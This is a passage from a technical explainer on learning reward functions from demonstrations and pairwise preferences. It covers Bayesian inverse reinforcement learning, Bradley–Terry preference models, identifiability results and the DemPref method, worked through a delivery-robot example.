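where $f$ is a network and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's own probability for the action. When $D$ settles at 50%, $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which still ranks the actions. AIRL also splits $f$ into a reward and a correction for where the action leads, and keeps the reward.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum in the reward with a neural network. The gradient keeps the same structure, so training still raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the model predicts.

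### Keeping a probability for every reward

Maximum likelihood returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability for every candidate reward $R$. They begin with a prior and update it by Bayes' rule on the demonstrated pairs of state and action:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a;R))}.$$

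Here $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the result is the posterior. This is the turn-by-turn model again, so it has the same bias as in the taxi comparison. If a person chooses a whole route at once, as the robot's owner does, the turn-by-turn and whole-route versions are the same.

This model allows the demonstrator to make mistakes and the prior to include outside knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir also show that, given a complete, optimal policy and a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward. So anyone using its heuristic implicitly assumes, before seeing any evidence, that some rewards are more likely than others.

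Evaluating each candidate reward takes a lot of computation, because it means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem to find $Q^*$. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the candidates. It changes the reward slightly at each step, keeps the previous optimal policy, and repairs that policy only if it is no longer optimal. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where the demonstrators were slightly suboptimal programs, its estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's method. Seventeen years later, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested its own sampler, ValueWalk, against PolicyWalk.

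The delivery robot has only three candidates, so it can calculate the posterior exactly. If $w=1$, the exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C are 0.018, 0.050 and 0.018, so the owner drives B with probability $0.050/0.086 = 0.58$. The same calculation gives 0.26 if $w=0$ and 0.27 if $w=3$. Since the prior is flat, dividing these three probabilities by their total of 1.10 gives posterior probabilities of 0.24 for $w=0$, 0.52 for $w=1$ and 0.24 for $w=3$.

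The value 1 is now the most likely, but 0 and 3 are still almost exactly tied, so the demonstration doesn't show which route to take if someone blocks B. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot seeking the best average result can plan with the posterior mean. Here the demonstration moves the mean of $w$ only from 1.33 to 1.25, and the robot takes B either way.

### Fitting a reward to preferences

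A preference needs no sum over all trajectories, because the choice set has only two members. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward $\hat r$ over each clip, turn the difference into a probability $\hat P$ with the Bradley–Terry model, and minimise

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu(1)\log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2) \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

over all the recorded comparisons. Here $\mu$ is each clip's share of the vote, so it is 1 for a clear winner and 0 for the loser. This is the cross-entropy loss, and for clear-cut answers it equals minus the log-likelihood. A model that gave the winning clip a probability of 0.9 pays a penalty of 0.11. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Fitting the reward is thus supervised learning, with no policy to train inside the calculation.

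Suppose the robot asks its owner to compare A with C, and the owner prefers A. If $w=0$, A is worse by 3, and the owner would give this answer with probability 0.05. If $w=1$, the routes tie, so the probability is 0.5. If $w=3$, A is better by 6, and the answer is nearly certain. Dividing each probability by their total gives the last row below.

| | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
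| Probability of driving B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after one drive along B | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Probability of preferring A to C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Posterior after preferring A to C | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The answer almost eliminates $w=0$. It also raises the mean of $w$ to 2.26. At that value, A scores −4 and B scores −4.26, so a robot that plans with the mean switches from B to A. If the true $w$ is 1, this switch is a mistake, and an owner with $w=1$ would give the misleading answer half the time.

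If $w$ can take any value, this single answer has no best fit, because A's lead over C is $3w-3$ and the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows. The drive along B, by contrast, had a best fit at 1.23, because a higher $w$ favours A over B and a lower one favours C. Christiano and colleagues prevent this unlimited growth in their networks by penalising large parameters. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes when one clip is far better. With that assumption, the robot's posterior after a person prefers A to C becomes 0.06, 0.32 and 0.62, which makes $w=0$ twice as probable as it was without the assumption.

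The reward then has to train a policy, and the policy's behaviour supplies new clips to compare. Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward to all the answers collected so far.

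The results were impressive for 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human answers came close to matching training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal on most of them but never beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour, though it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips. However, each experiment with human answers on the robotics tasks and games was run only once, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves.

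Step 2 has to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward captured only part of the task, because the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless volleys.

### What comparisons can recover

A low loss shows that the reward predicts people's answers, but it doesn't show that people have such a reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts instead from the probability that one option beats the other in each pair people compare. A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities only if the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ always equal $h(y)/h(y')$ for some positive function $h$, which is then the exponential of the reward. Circular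 preferences violate this condition. Suppose the owner picks route A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 70%. No three rewards can reproduce these probabilities, and if the owner makes each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three routes the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that even when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real probabilities (in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ), weighting each pair by how often people compare it. In that case, the learned reward depends on which pairs the researchers happened to ask about, as well as on what people want. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data fitted the model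 and by 6.6 points when they didn't. More data would not remove all of the larger error.

One case where the model does fit is when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The recovered reward is then

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

where $p_+(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ among the winners and $p_-(y)$ its probability among the losers. Editing a bad answer into a good one breaks this independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a warning sign that the model may be wrong for the data.

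How quickly the robot can learn the reward depends on margin, the difference in reward between the options, and on connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs cover the pairs that matter later. If the robot kept a separate score for each route and the owner compared only A with C, the robot would learn nothing about B. If it instead uses the formula to calculate each route's reward from minutes and metres, the same answers give information about $w$, which also determines B's reward.

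Pukdee and colleagues also trained language reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, and the one trained on SHP 78%. Models trained on the other two datasets, which emphasise safety, were right 74% and 75% of the time. The safety datasets had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity to the test pairs. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

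Some methods use the same preference data without fitting a separate reward. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) fit the function $Q$ directly to the preferences, since the reward and $Q$ determine each other for a fixed policy. They show that in the single-step setting of language models, their method reduces to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published the same year. Both methods leave the reward implicit, so they are not among those that build one explicit reward from two sources.

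### Demonstrations and preferences compared

Demonstrating a task takes more skill than judging it, and some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's, which people find hard to control. Judging is also cheap: they estimated that 5,000 judgments take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. But demonstrations can cost even less where people already do the task. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers produced 100,000 miles of demonstrations in the course of their work.

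A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. It selects one trajectory from all possible ones. If there are 3.5 billion possible routes, that gives up to 32 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A comparison with two possible answers carries at most 1 bit. Hejna and Sadigh note that learning a reward from preferences usually takes thousands of answers.

But much of the information in a demonstration may have nothing to do with the reward. Averaged over everything the delivery robot's owner might do, one demonstration provides 0.48 bits about $w$. Comparing A with C provides 0.57 bits, B with C 0.34, and A with B 0.22. So with only three routes, a good question can provide more information than a demonstration, while a poor one can provide less than half as much. Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per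 clip but less useful per frame.

Demonstrations mostly leave out bad behaviour, so the model has to include it in the choice set. The drive along B was evidence against $w=0$ only because C was among the options. Without C, the same drive gives posterior probabilities of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, with $w=0$ the most probable, because it shows only that the owner accepted a metre beside the fragile objects to save two minutes. Sampling methods have a similar weakness, because a bad trajectory that is never sampled adds nothing to the estimate of $Z$. Sun and van der Schaar add that a learner with no access to the environment can't try anything the demonstrations leave out.

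With preferences, people can judge only behaviour that the agent produces and the system shows them. They can mark bad behaviour as bad, but they can't point out good behaviour that the agent never produces. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car. People helped by preferring any clip that showed some progress towards overtaking, but a single demonstration of overtaking would have shown the agent what to aim for.

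An agent that matches its demonstrator's features cannot do much better than the demonstrator, but one that maximises an inferred reward can do somewhat better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Suppose the owner's true $w$ is 1.23 and the owner drives A on 27% of trips, B on 59% and C on 14%. The maximum-entropy fit recovers 1.23, and a robot that maximises this reward always takes B. Its average reward is −3.23, compared with −3.64 for the owner. If the owner instead makes the same mistake on every trip, the method fits the mistake as if it were a preference.

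Preferences involve no demonstrator, so nobody's skill at the task limits how well the agent can do. In Enduro, the agent trained on people's comparisons outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. The agent does depend on people being able to tell better behavior from worse. Christiano and colleagues suspect it failed at Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

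## One choice model for demonstrations and preferences

Under the Boltzmann choice model, the probability of a demonstration has the same form as the probability of an answer to a comparison, except that the options differ. So one can judge a candidate reward by how well it explains both the owner's drive along B and their preference for A over C.

### Demonstrations as answers

Statisticians have long studied preference elicitation, the problem of finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated inverse reinforcement learning as a case of this problem. They started with a prior over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did, and added a second prior over how someone with a given reward would behave. The second prior used Boltzmann choices with an unknown $\beta$, so their method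 estimates how reliable the demonstrator is as well as what the demonstrator wants. A different theory of behaviour could replace the second prior without changing the rest of the method.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on randomly generated environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. A policy trained on the inferred reward consistently did better than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal, while three earlier methods on average did not. But the demonstrators were programs that made exactly the kind of random mistakes the method assumed, so the result may not carry over to people. They also used only demonstrations as data, and they mention asking questions as a promising direction but don't pursue it.

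### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues gave the general version in 2020. They call a piece of feedback a reward-rational choice if one can model it as picking, approximately, the option with the highest reward. Doing so requires a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, a rationality coefficient $\beta$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of choosing $c$ is then

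$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}.$$

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced. The options are trajectories in both cases, so the grounding function leaves them unchanged.

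Grounding matters when the options are not themselves trajectories, such as when they are words. Suppose the delivery robot's owner can either tell it to keep away from the fragile objects or say nothing. We could ground the instruction to route A and silence to a random pick among the three routes. If $w=3$, the instruction is worth −4 and silence averages −6.33, so with $\beta=1$ the owner gives the instruction with probability 0.91. If $w=0$, the instruction is still worth −4 but silence averages −2.33, and the probability falls to 0.16. The instruction is therefore evidence that $w$ is high. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop button in a similar way, grounding a press to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still.

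The choice set is explicit in a comparison but implicit in a demonstration. An implicit set lets a person choose among far more options than anyone could show them, but the researcher has to guess what those options were, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. Zeng and colleagues point out the same limitation for language models, where calculating the likelihood of an expert's answer requires knowing all the possible answers.

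If the person never makes mistakes, each choice constrains the chosen option's reward to be at least as high as that of every other option. In Jeon and colleagues' grid world with the rug, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards that make the goal undesirable, because its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) builds on partial orderings instead of single choices.

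### The joint likelihood

Suppose a person gives $n$ demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ and answers $m$ comparisons, preferring $\xi_j^+$ to $\xi_j^-$ in the $j$th. Let $r_\theta$ be a parametric reward and $\Xi$ the set of all trajectories. The joint log-likelihood is

$$\begin{aligned} L(\theta) = {} & \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi_i) - \log \sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi))\right] \\ & + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_P \left(r_\theta(\xi_j^+) - r_\theta(\xi_j^-)\right)\right)}. \end{aligned}$$

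The first line scores the demonstrations and the second scores the preferences. Both use the same $\theta$, so each observation helps determine a single reward. Jeon and colleagues write the formula as a product over any mixture of feedback types, and taking the logarithm gives this sum. The demonstration term still requires the sum over all trajectories, which is hard to compute.

The rationality coefficients, $\beta_D$ for demonstrations and $\beta_P$ for preferences, set the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence. If $\beta_P$ were 0, the answers would have no effect on the learned reward, and a wrong value gives one source too much influence. Averaging can also change the weights by accident. Zeng and colleagues write each likelihood as an average over its own dataset. With one drive and 1,000 answers, adding the two averages would give the drive 1,000 times as much weight, relative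 to the answers, as the joint likelihood does.

Adding the terms is correct only if the observations are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that someone who already knew the reward would learn nothing about one choice from another. The drive and the answer can be strongly related, but only through the reward.

### The delivery robot's calculation

The robot has seen its owner drive along B, and the owner has said that A is better than C. With both coefficients equal to 1 and a flat prior, the robot multiplies the two probabilities for each value of $w$ and divides by the total.

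| | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of driving B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Probability of preferring A to C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.288 | 0.268 |
| Posterior after both | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Most of the evidence against $w=0$ comes from the answer, which is about 10 times as probable if $w=1$ as if $w=0$, while the drive is only about twice as probable. The drive favours $w=1$ over $w=3$ by a factor of 2.1, but the answer favours $w=3$ over $w=1$ by a factor of 2.0, so they nearly cancel out.

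Combining the drive with the answer changes what the robot does. After the answer alone, the mean of $w$ was 2.26 and the robot took A. With the drive included, the mean is 1.92, so B averages −3.92 against −4 for A, and the robot takes B. The combination also helps the robot choose if someone blocks B. The drive alone left $w=0$ and $w=3$ almost tied, but now $w=3$ is about 22 times as probable, so the robot should take A if B is blocked.

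If $w$ can take any value, the answer alone has no best fit, because a higher $w$ always fits it better. The best fit to the drive alone is 1.23, and the best fit to both is about 1.72, where a small increase in $w$ would improve the fit to the answer as much as it would worsen the fit to the drive.

Suppose the robot asks about A and C again a minute later, and the owner remembers the first answer and repeats it. The formula treats this as a second independent choice, and the posterior becomes 0.001, 0.35 and 0.65. The mean rises to 2.30 and the robot switches to A, although the repeated answer adds no information. A similar problem occurs if the owner is in an unusual hurry both when demonstrating the drive and when answering. Basing the next question on earlier answers doesn't cause this problem, because the formula needs only the probability of the answer given the question.

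The formula also leaves out the person's choice of feedback type, which may itself be informative when several types are available. If the owner switches the robot off when they could have corrected its path, that suggests switching it off was the better response. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and propose modelling it as another reward-rational choice.

### Rewards that make the same choices likely

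Some reward functions differ but lead to the same choices, so no amount of data is enough to tell them apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions cannot be determined from each kind of evidence, given unlimited data and a correct choice model.

Constant shifts are the simplest case. Because of them, Zeng and colleagues note, the best reward for a set of preferences is unique only after someone fixes the reward of one reference action. But comparing clips of different lengths can reveal a constant added to every step, because adding 1 per step adds 10 to a ten-step clip and only 5 to a five-step one.

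Even together, demonstrations and preferences also can't separate the scale of the reward from $\beta$. They show only how the coefficients for the two kinds of data compare, for example that the owner's answers are twice as reliable as the owner's driving. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that learns a separate noise level for each response. It removes the ambiguity with extra data on the probability that each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds.

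A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step discounts the reward. Suppose there is a checkpoint halfway along route B with a potential of 5, every other place has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot gains 5 on reaching the checkpoint and loses 5 on leaving it, so the total for B is the same as before.

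Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a change never affects which policy is optimal. They also proved that no other change has this guarantee in every environment, except multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant. They wanted to help designers add hints to a reward without causing bugs. When inferring a reward, the same theorem means that demonstrations can't show whether the reward includes such hints.

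Demonstrations also cannot distinguish between some rewards when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a robot calls a lift that comes at once half the time and late the other half. A reward of −1 for a prompt lift and −5 for a late one averages −3, and so does a reward of −5 for a prompt lift and −1 for a late one. A demonstrator would therefore behave the same way under either reward. A person's preference between a trip with a prompt lift and a trip with a late one would distinguish the two.

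The next table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues. It leaves out situations that can't occur or that nobody can reach. The results for people who make mistakes apply when $\beta$ is known.

| Unlimited evidence | Changes to the reward that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann mistakes | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the random outcomes of an action |
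| Comparisons of whole trajectories with Boltzmann mistakes | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
| Comparisons of clips of any length with Boltzmann mistakes | None |
| Comparisons of clips of any length without mistakes | Rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

Mistakes make the owner's choices more informative here. An owner who always prefers A to C shows only that $w$ is above 1. If the owner picks A in 75% of many independent comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$ gives $3w - 3 = \log 3$, so $w$ is about 1.37. But this precision depends on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the model assumes. The assumption about how people judge clips matters too. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that rewards are easier to identify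 if people judge a clip by its regret, roughly how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, than if they judge it by its total reward.

A robot often doesn't need the exact reward. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate rewards and eliminated those that conflicted with a hand-written reward, an improved trajectory and one comparison. The several candidates that remained all led to the right movements in all four environments. Skalse and colleagues find more generally that most sources of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment they came from. The exception is comparisons without mistakes, which may not be enough when outcomes are random.

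The remaining ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. If someone repairs the lift so it always comes immediately, the two lift rewards give values of −1 and −5 for the same action, and only one is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward learned from demonstrations may have any value where the outcome probabilities have changed.

They also prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each reveals some difference that the other misses. Demonstrations and comparisons don't meet that condition in the table, because a complete set of comparisons between whole trajectories reveals every difference that demonstrations do, and some that demonstrations miss. In the limit of unlimited data, adding demonstrations to preferences therefore doesn't reduce the ambiguity any further.

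### Complete comparisons and single demonstrations

That seems to conflict with the common claim that a demonstration carries more information than a comparison. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Machine teaching means choosing the examples that teach a learner the most. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose without mistakes, so every choice rules out some of the possible weights. They prove that a complete set of comparisons leaves a smaller range of weights than unlimited demonstrations do. It also leaves a smaller range than unlimited corrections or unlimited emergency stops do.

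For example, suppose the delivery robot's owner never makes mistakes and has a $w$ of 1.25. The owner always drives B, which is consistent with any $w$ from 0.5 to 2, no matter how often the robot sees it. A complete set of comparisons also includes A against C, two routes this owner would never drive. The owner prefers A, so $w$ must be at least 1, which narrows the range to between 1 and 2.

The proof follows the same reasoning. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory is at least as good as each alternative from the same starting point, and a complete set of comparisons includes all of those judgements. The comparisons also rank the alternatives against each other, which demonstrations never do.

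These extra rankings don't always help. An owner with $w=3$ always drives A, which shows that $w$ is at least 2. Comparisons would show that the owner prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, which require $w$ to be at least 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively. None of these narrows the range further. Larian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one comparison rules out weights that the demonstrations allow. Their comparisons can also involve any two trajectories, including ones with different starting points.

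With only a few observations, demonstrations narrow the range of possible weights more than comparisons do. A single drive along B sets both ends of the range, from 0.5 to 2, while a single comparison sets only one end. Larian and colleagues measured this in a small grid world with two features, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest range of weights at every amount of feedback, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more pieces. The researchers expect comparisons to overtake demonstrations eventually, but comparisons were still behind at 20 pieces.

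The two claims are compatible because one concerns a single item and the other a complete set. For a robot with 3.5 billion possible routes, a complete set would cover about six billion billion pairs, so the single-item result is usually more relevant. Even that result is only a tendency, since comparing A with C gave the delivery robot slightly more information on average than a drive did. The reason to use both kinds of data is that data are limited. For the owner with $w=1.25$, one drive and one comparison of A with C narrow the range to between 1 and 2, which is as narrow as a complete set of comparisons could make it. In grid-world tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were likewise more useful at first and comparisons later.

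More data from the same building can't narrow that range, but data from a second building might. If the owner takes a shortcut there that saves three minutes and passes fragile objects for two metres, then $w$ is at most 1.5. In a building without fragile objects, no feedback would give information about $w$. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences between trajectories that never occur in the first, then even unlimited feedback from the first leaves some weights that the second could rule out.

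They then built an algorithm that first chooses the most informative environments, then the most informative feedback within them. They tested it in two kinds of grid world, generating 50 layouts of each and keeping 10 for testing. In the simpler kind, the resulting rewards led to optimal behaviour on the test layouts, while spreading the same amount of feedback at random gave worse results. In the other kind, which contained lava, random comparisons did particularly badly because the two trajectories being compared seldom differed in whether they touched lava. Combining demonstrations with another type of feedback also gave nearly optimal results when the algorithm chose the examples.

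The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and used it to choose the examples. A robot learning from a person doesn't know the reward, so it has to choose its questions using only what it has learned so far.

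## Demonstrations as a prior, preferences as chosen questions

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) presents a method called DemPref. The robot first uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then chooses comparison questions to refine it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) extends DemPref by changing how the robot chooses its questions and adding a rule for when to stop.

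Both papers mainly study simulated vehicles and robot arms, and few people can control a robot arm well. Even a skilful demonstration can misrepresent what a person wants. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves.

### How DemPref works

DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of a few known features, $\theta^\top \Phi(\xi)$, and limits the length of the vector $\theta$ to 1. Training goes as follows:

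1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, for example by remote control.
2. The robot starts with every $\theta$ equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to turn the demonstrations into a belief about $\theta$.
3. The robot searches for the two trajectories whose comparison it expects to be most useful.
4. The person picks one of them.
5. The robot multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by the probability that a person with those weights would give this answer, rescales the results to add up to 1, and returns to step 3.

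For a given set of observations, these updates produce the same posterior as the joint likelihood, whatever the order. Demonstrations come first because they affect which questions the robot asks.

A belief about several weights usually has no simple formula, so Bıyık and colleagues represent it with a sample of weight vectors. They draw the sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each vector in proportion to its probability. They then estimate averages over the belief by averaging over the sample.

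Step 2 involves a shortcut. Both papers write the belief after demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ as

$$b_0(\theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\, \theta^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\xi_i)\right),$$

which leaves out the partition function $Z(\theta)$, the sum over all trajectories. That saves a lot of computing, but it can distort the belief. After the drive along B, the delivery robot gave $w=0$, 1 and 3 probabilities of 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24. Without $Z$ they would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, because the one metre on route B would count against a high $w$ while the three metres the owner avoided on route C would count for nothing. Bıyık and colleagues set $\beta_D$ to only 0.02 in most experiments, which limits the influence of a demonstration and of any such error.

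In the 2019 version, the robot chooses questions by volume removal. Each answer lowers the probability of every $\theta$ under which it was unlikely, and the robot looks for a pair of trajectories where either answer would remove a lot of probability. A robot arm can move in so many ways that the search may settle on two bad trajectories, which people find hard to compare.

Palan and colleagues' remedy, Iterated Correction, reuses the demonstration. The robot shows it next to two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question, so the person always has at least one reasonable attempt to choose. The model treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. For example, a delivery robot owner with $w=1$ would rank the routes B, A, C with probability $0.58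 \times 0.50 = 0.29$.

### What one demonstration was worth

Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref on simulated people with known weights. The tasks were driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and moving a Fetch robot's arm to a goal while keeping it low and away from a box. They measured the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. One demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching, so the demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 questions. The setup describes runs of only 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or extrapolation.

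More demonstrations weren't always better. Three worked better than one in landing and in the early stages of driving, but worse in reaching. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the reaching demonstrations. The model treats three flawed demonstrations as independent evidence, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong weights and needs more answers to correct them.

Iterated Correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, with a poor demonstration, it took far more than 25 questions without Iterated Correction to do as well as 10 questions with it. With a good demonstration, it took about 20.

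Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm with both methods. They gave five demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration and answers to 15 questions for DemPref without Iterated Correction. With simulated people, these amounts of data had recovered the reward about equally well. After watching both trained robots in a changed layout, the participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref as a way of training robots (p = 0.02 for each). The robots trained only on demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal. Several had learned such a strong penalty for being near the obstacle that, when it stood closer than in training, the penalty outweighed the reward for reaching past it.

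Participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), although many had trouble steering the arm. Each question took about 45 seconds to compute, and the robot couldn't prepare questions in advance because each depended on the previous answer. In a Stanford AI Lab post, the researchers quote a participant who thought the demonstrations had taken less time overall. In the study, 15 questions were more useful to real people than four extra demonstrations. There was no questions-only condition, so the evidence that the one demonstration helped comes only from simulations.

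### Choosing a question by information gain

Volume removal has a basic flaw. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher than one that shows the same trajectory twice. The person can only answer such a question at random, so either answer halves the belief at every $\theta$, and rescaling then restores the original belief.

Nearly identical options are almost as useless. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, if only people could tell the two speeds apart. They proposed choosing questions by expected information gain, which the 2020 version of DemPref adopts. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, it is

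$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two possible answers, $H$ is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the robot's belief. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

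The delivery robot can do this calculation after it has seen the drive along B. If it asks the owner to choose between A and C, the probability that the owner chooses A is 0.05 if $w=0$, 0.50 if $w=1$ and 0.998 if $w=3$. Averaged over the robot's belief about $w$, this probability is 0.51, so the robot is about as uncertain of the answer as it can be, at 1.00 bits. If it knew $w$, its uncertainty would average 0.59 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.41 bits.

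| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Owner's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| B or C | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| A or B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| B or B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A against C is the best question because owners with $w=0$ and $w=3$ would almost certainly give opposite answers. It was worth 0.57 bits before the drive. The drive made $w=1$ more likely, and an owner with $w=1$ has no preference between A and C. Volume removal depends only on the robot's uncertainty, so it would rank the question of B against itself joint first and prefer A against B to B against C.

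The best next question depends on the owner's answer. If the owner prefers A, comparing A with B is worth 0.17 bits and comparing B with C is worth 0.15. If the owner prefers C, comparing B with C is worth 0.16 bits and comparing A with B only 0.03. But after an answer of A, asking the owner to compare A with C again scores highest under the formula, at another 0.32 bits, so a designer has to rule out repeated questions.

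A question that yields more bits doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of route. If the robot asks the owner to compare A and C, it still takes B whatever the answer, because the mean of $w$ becomes either 1.92 or 0.54 and B is the best route at both values. Comparing B and C yields fewer bits, but if the owner prefers C, the mean falls to 0.46 and the robot switches to C. The question about A and C is more useful if someone later blocks B. Information gain measures how much the robot learns about $w$, but how useful that is depends on the choices the robot will face.

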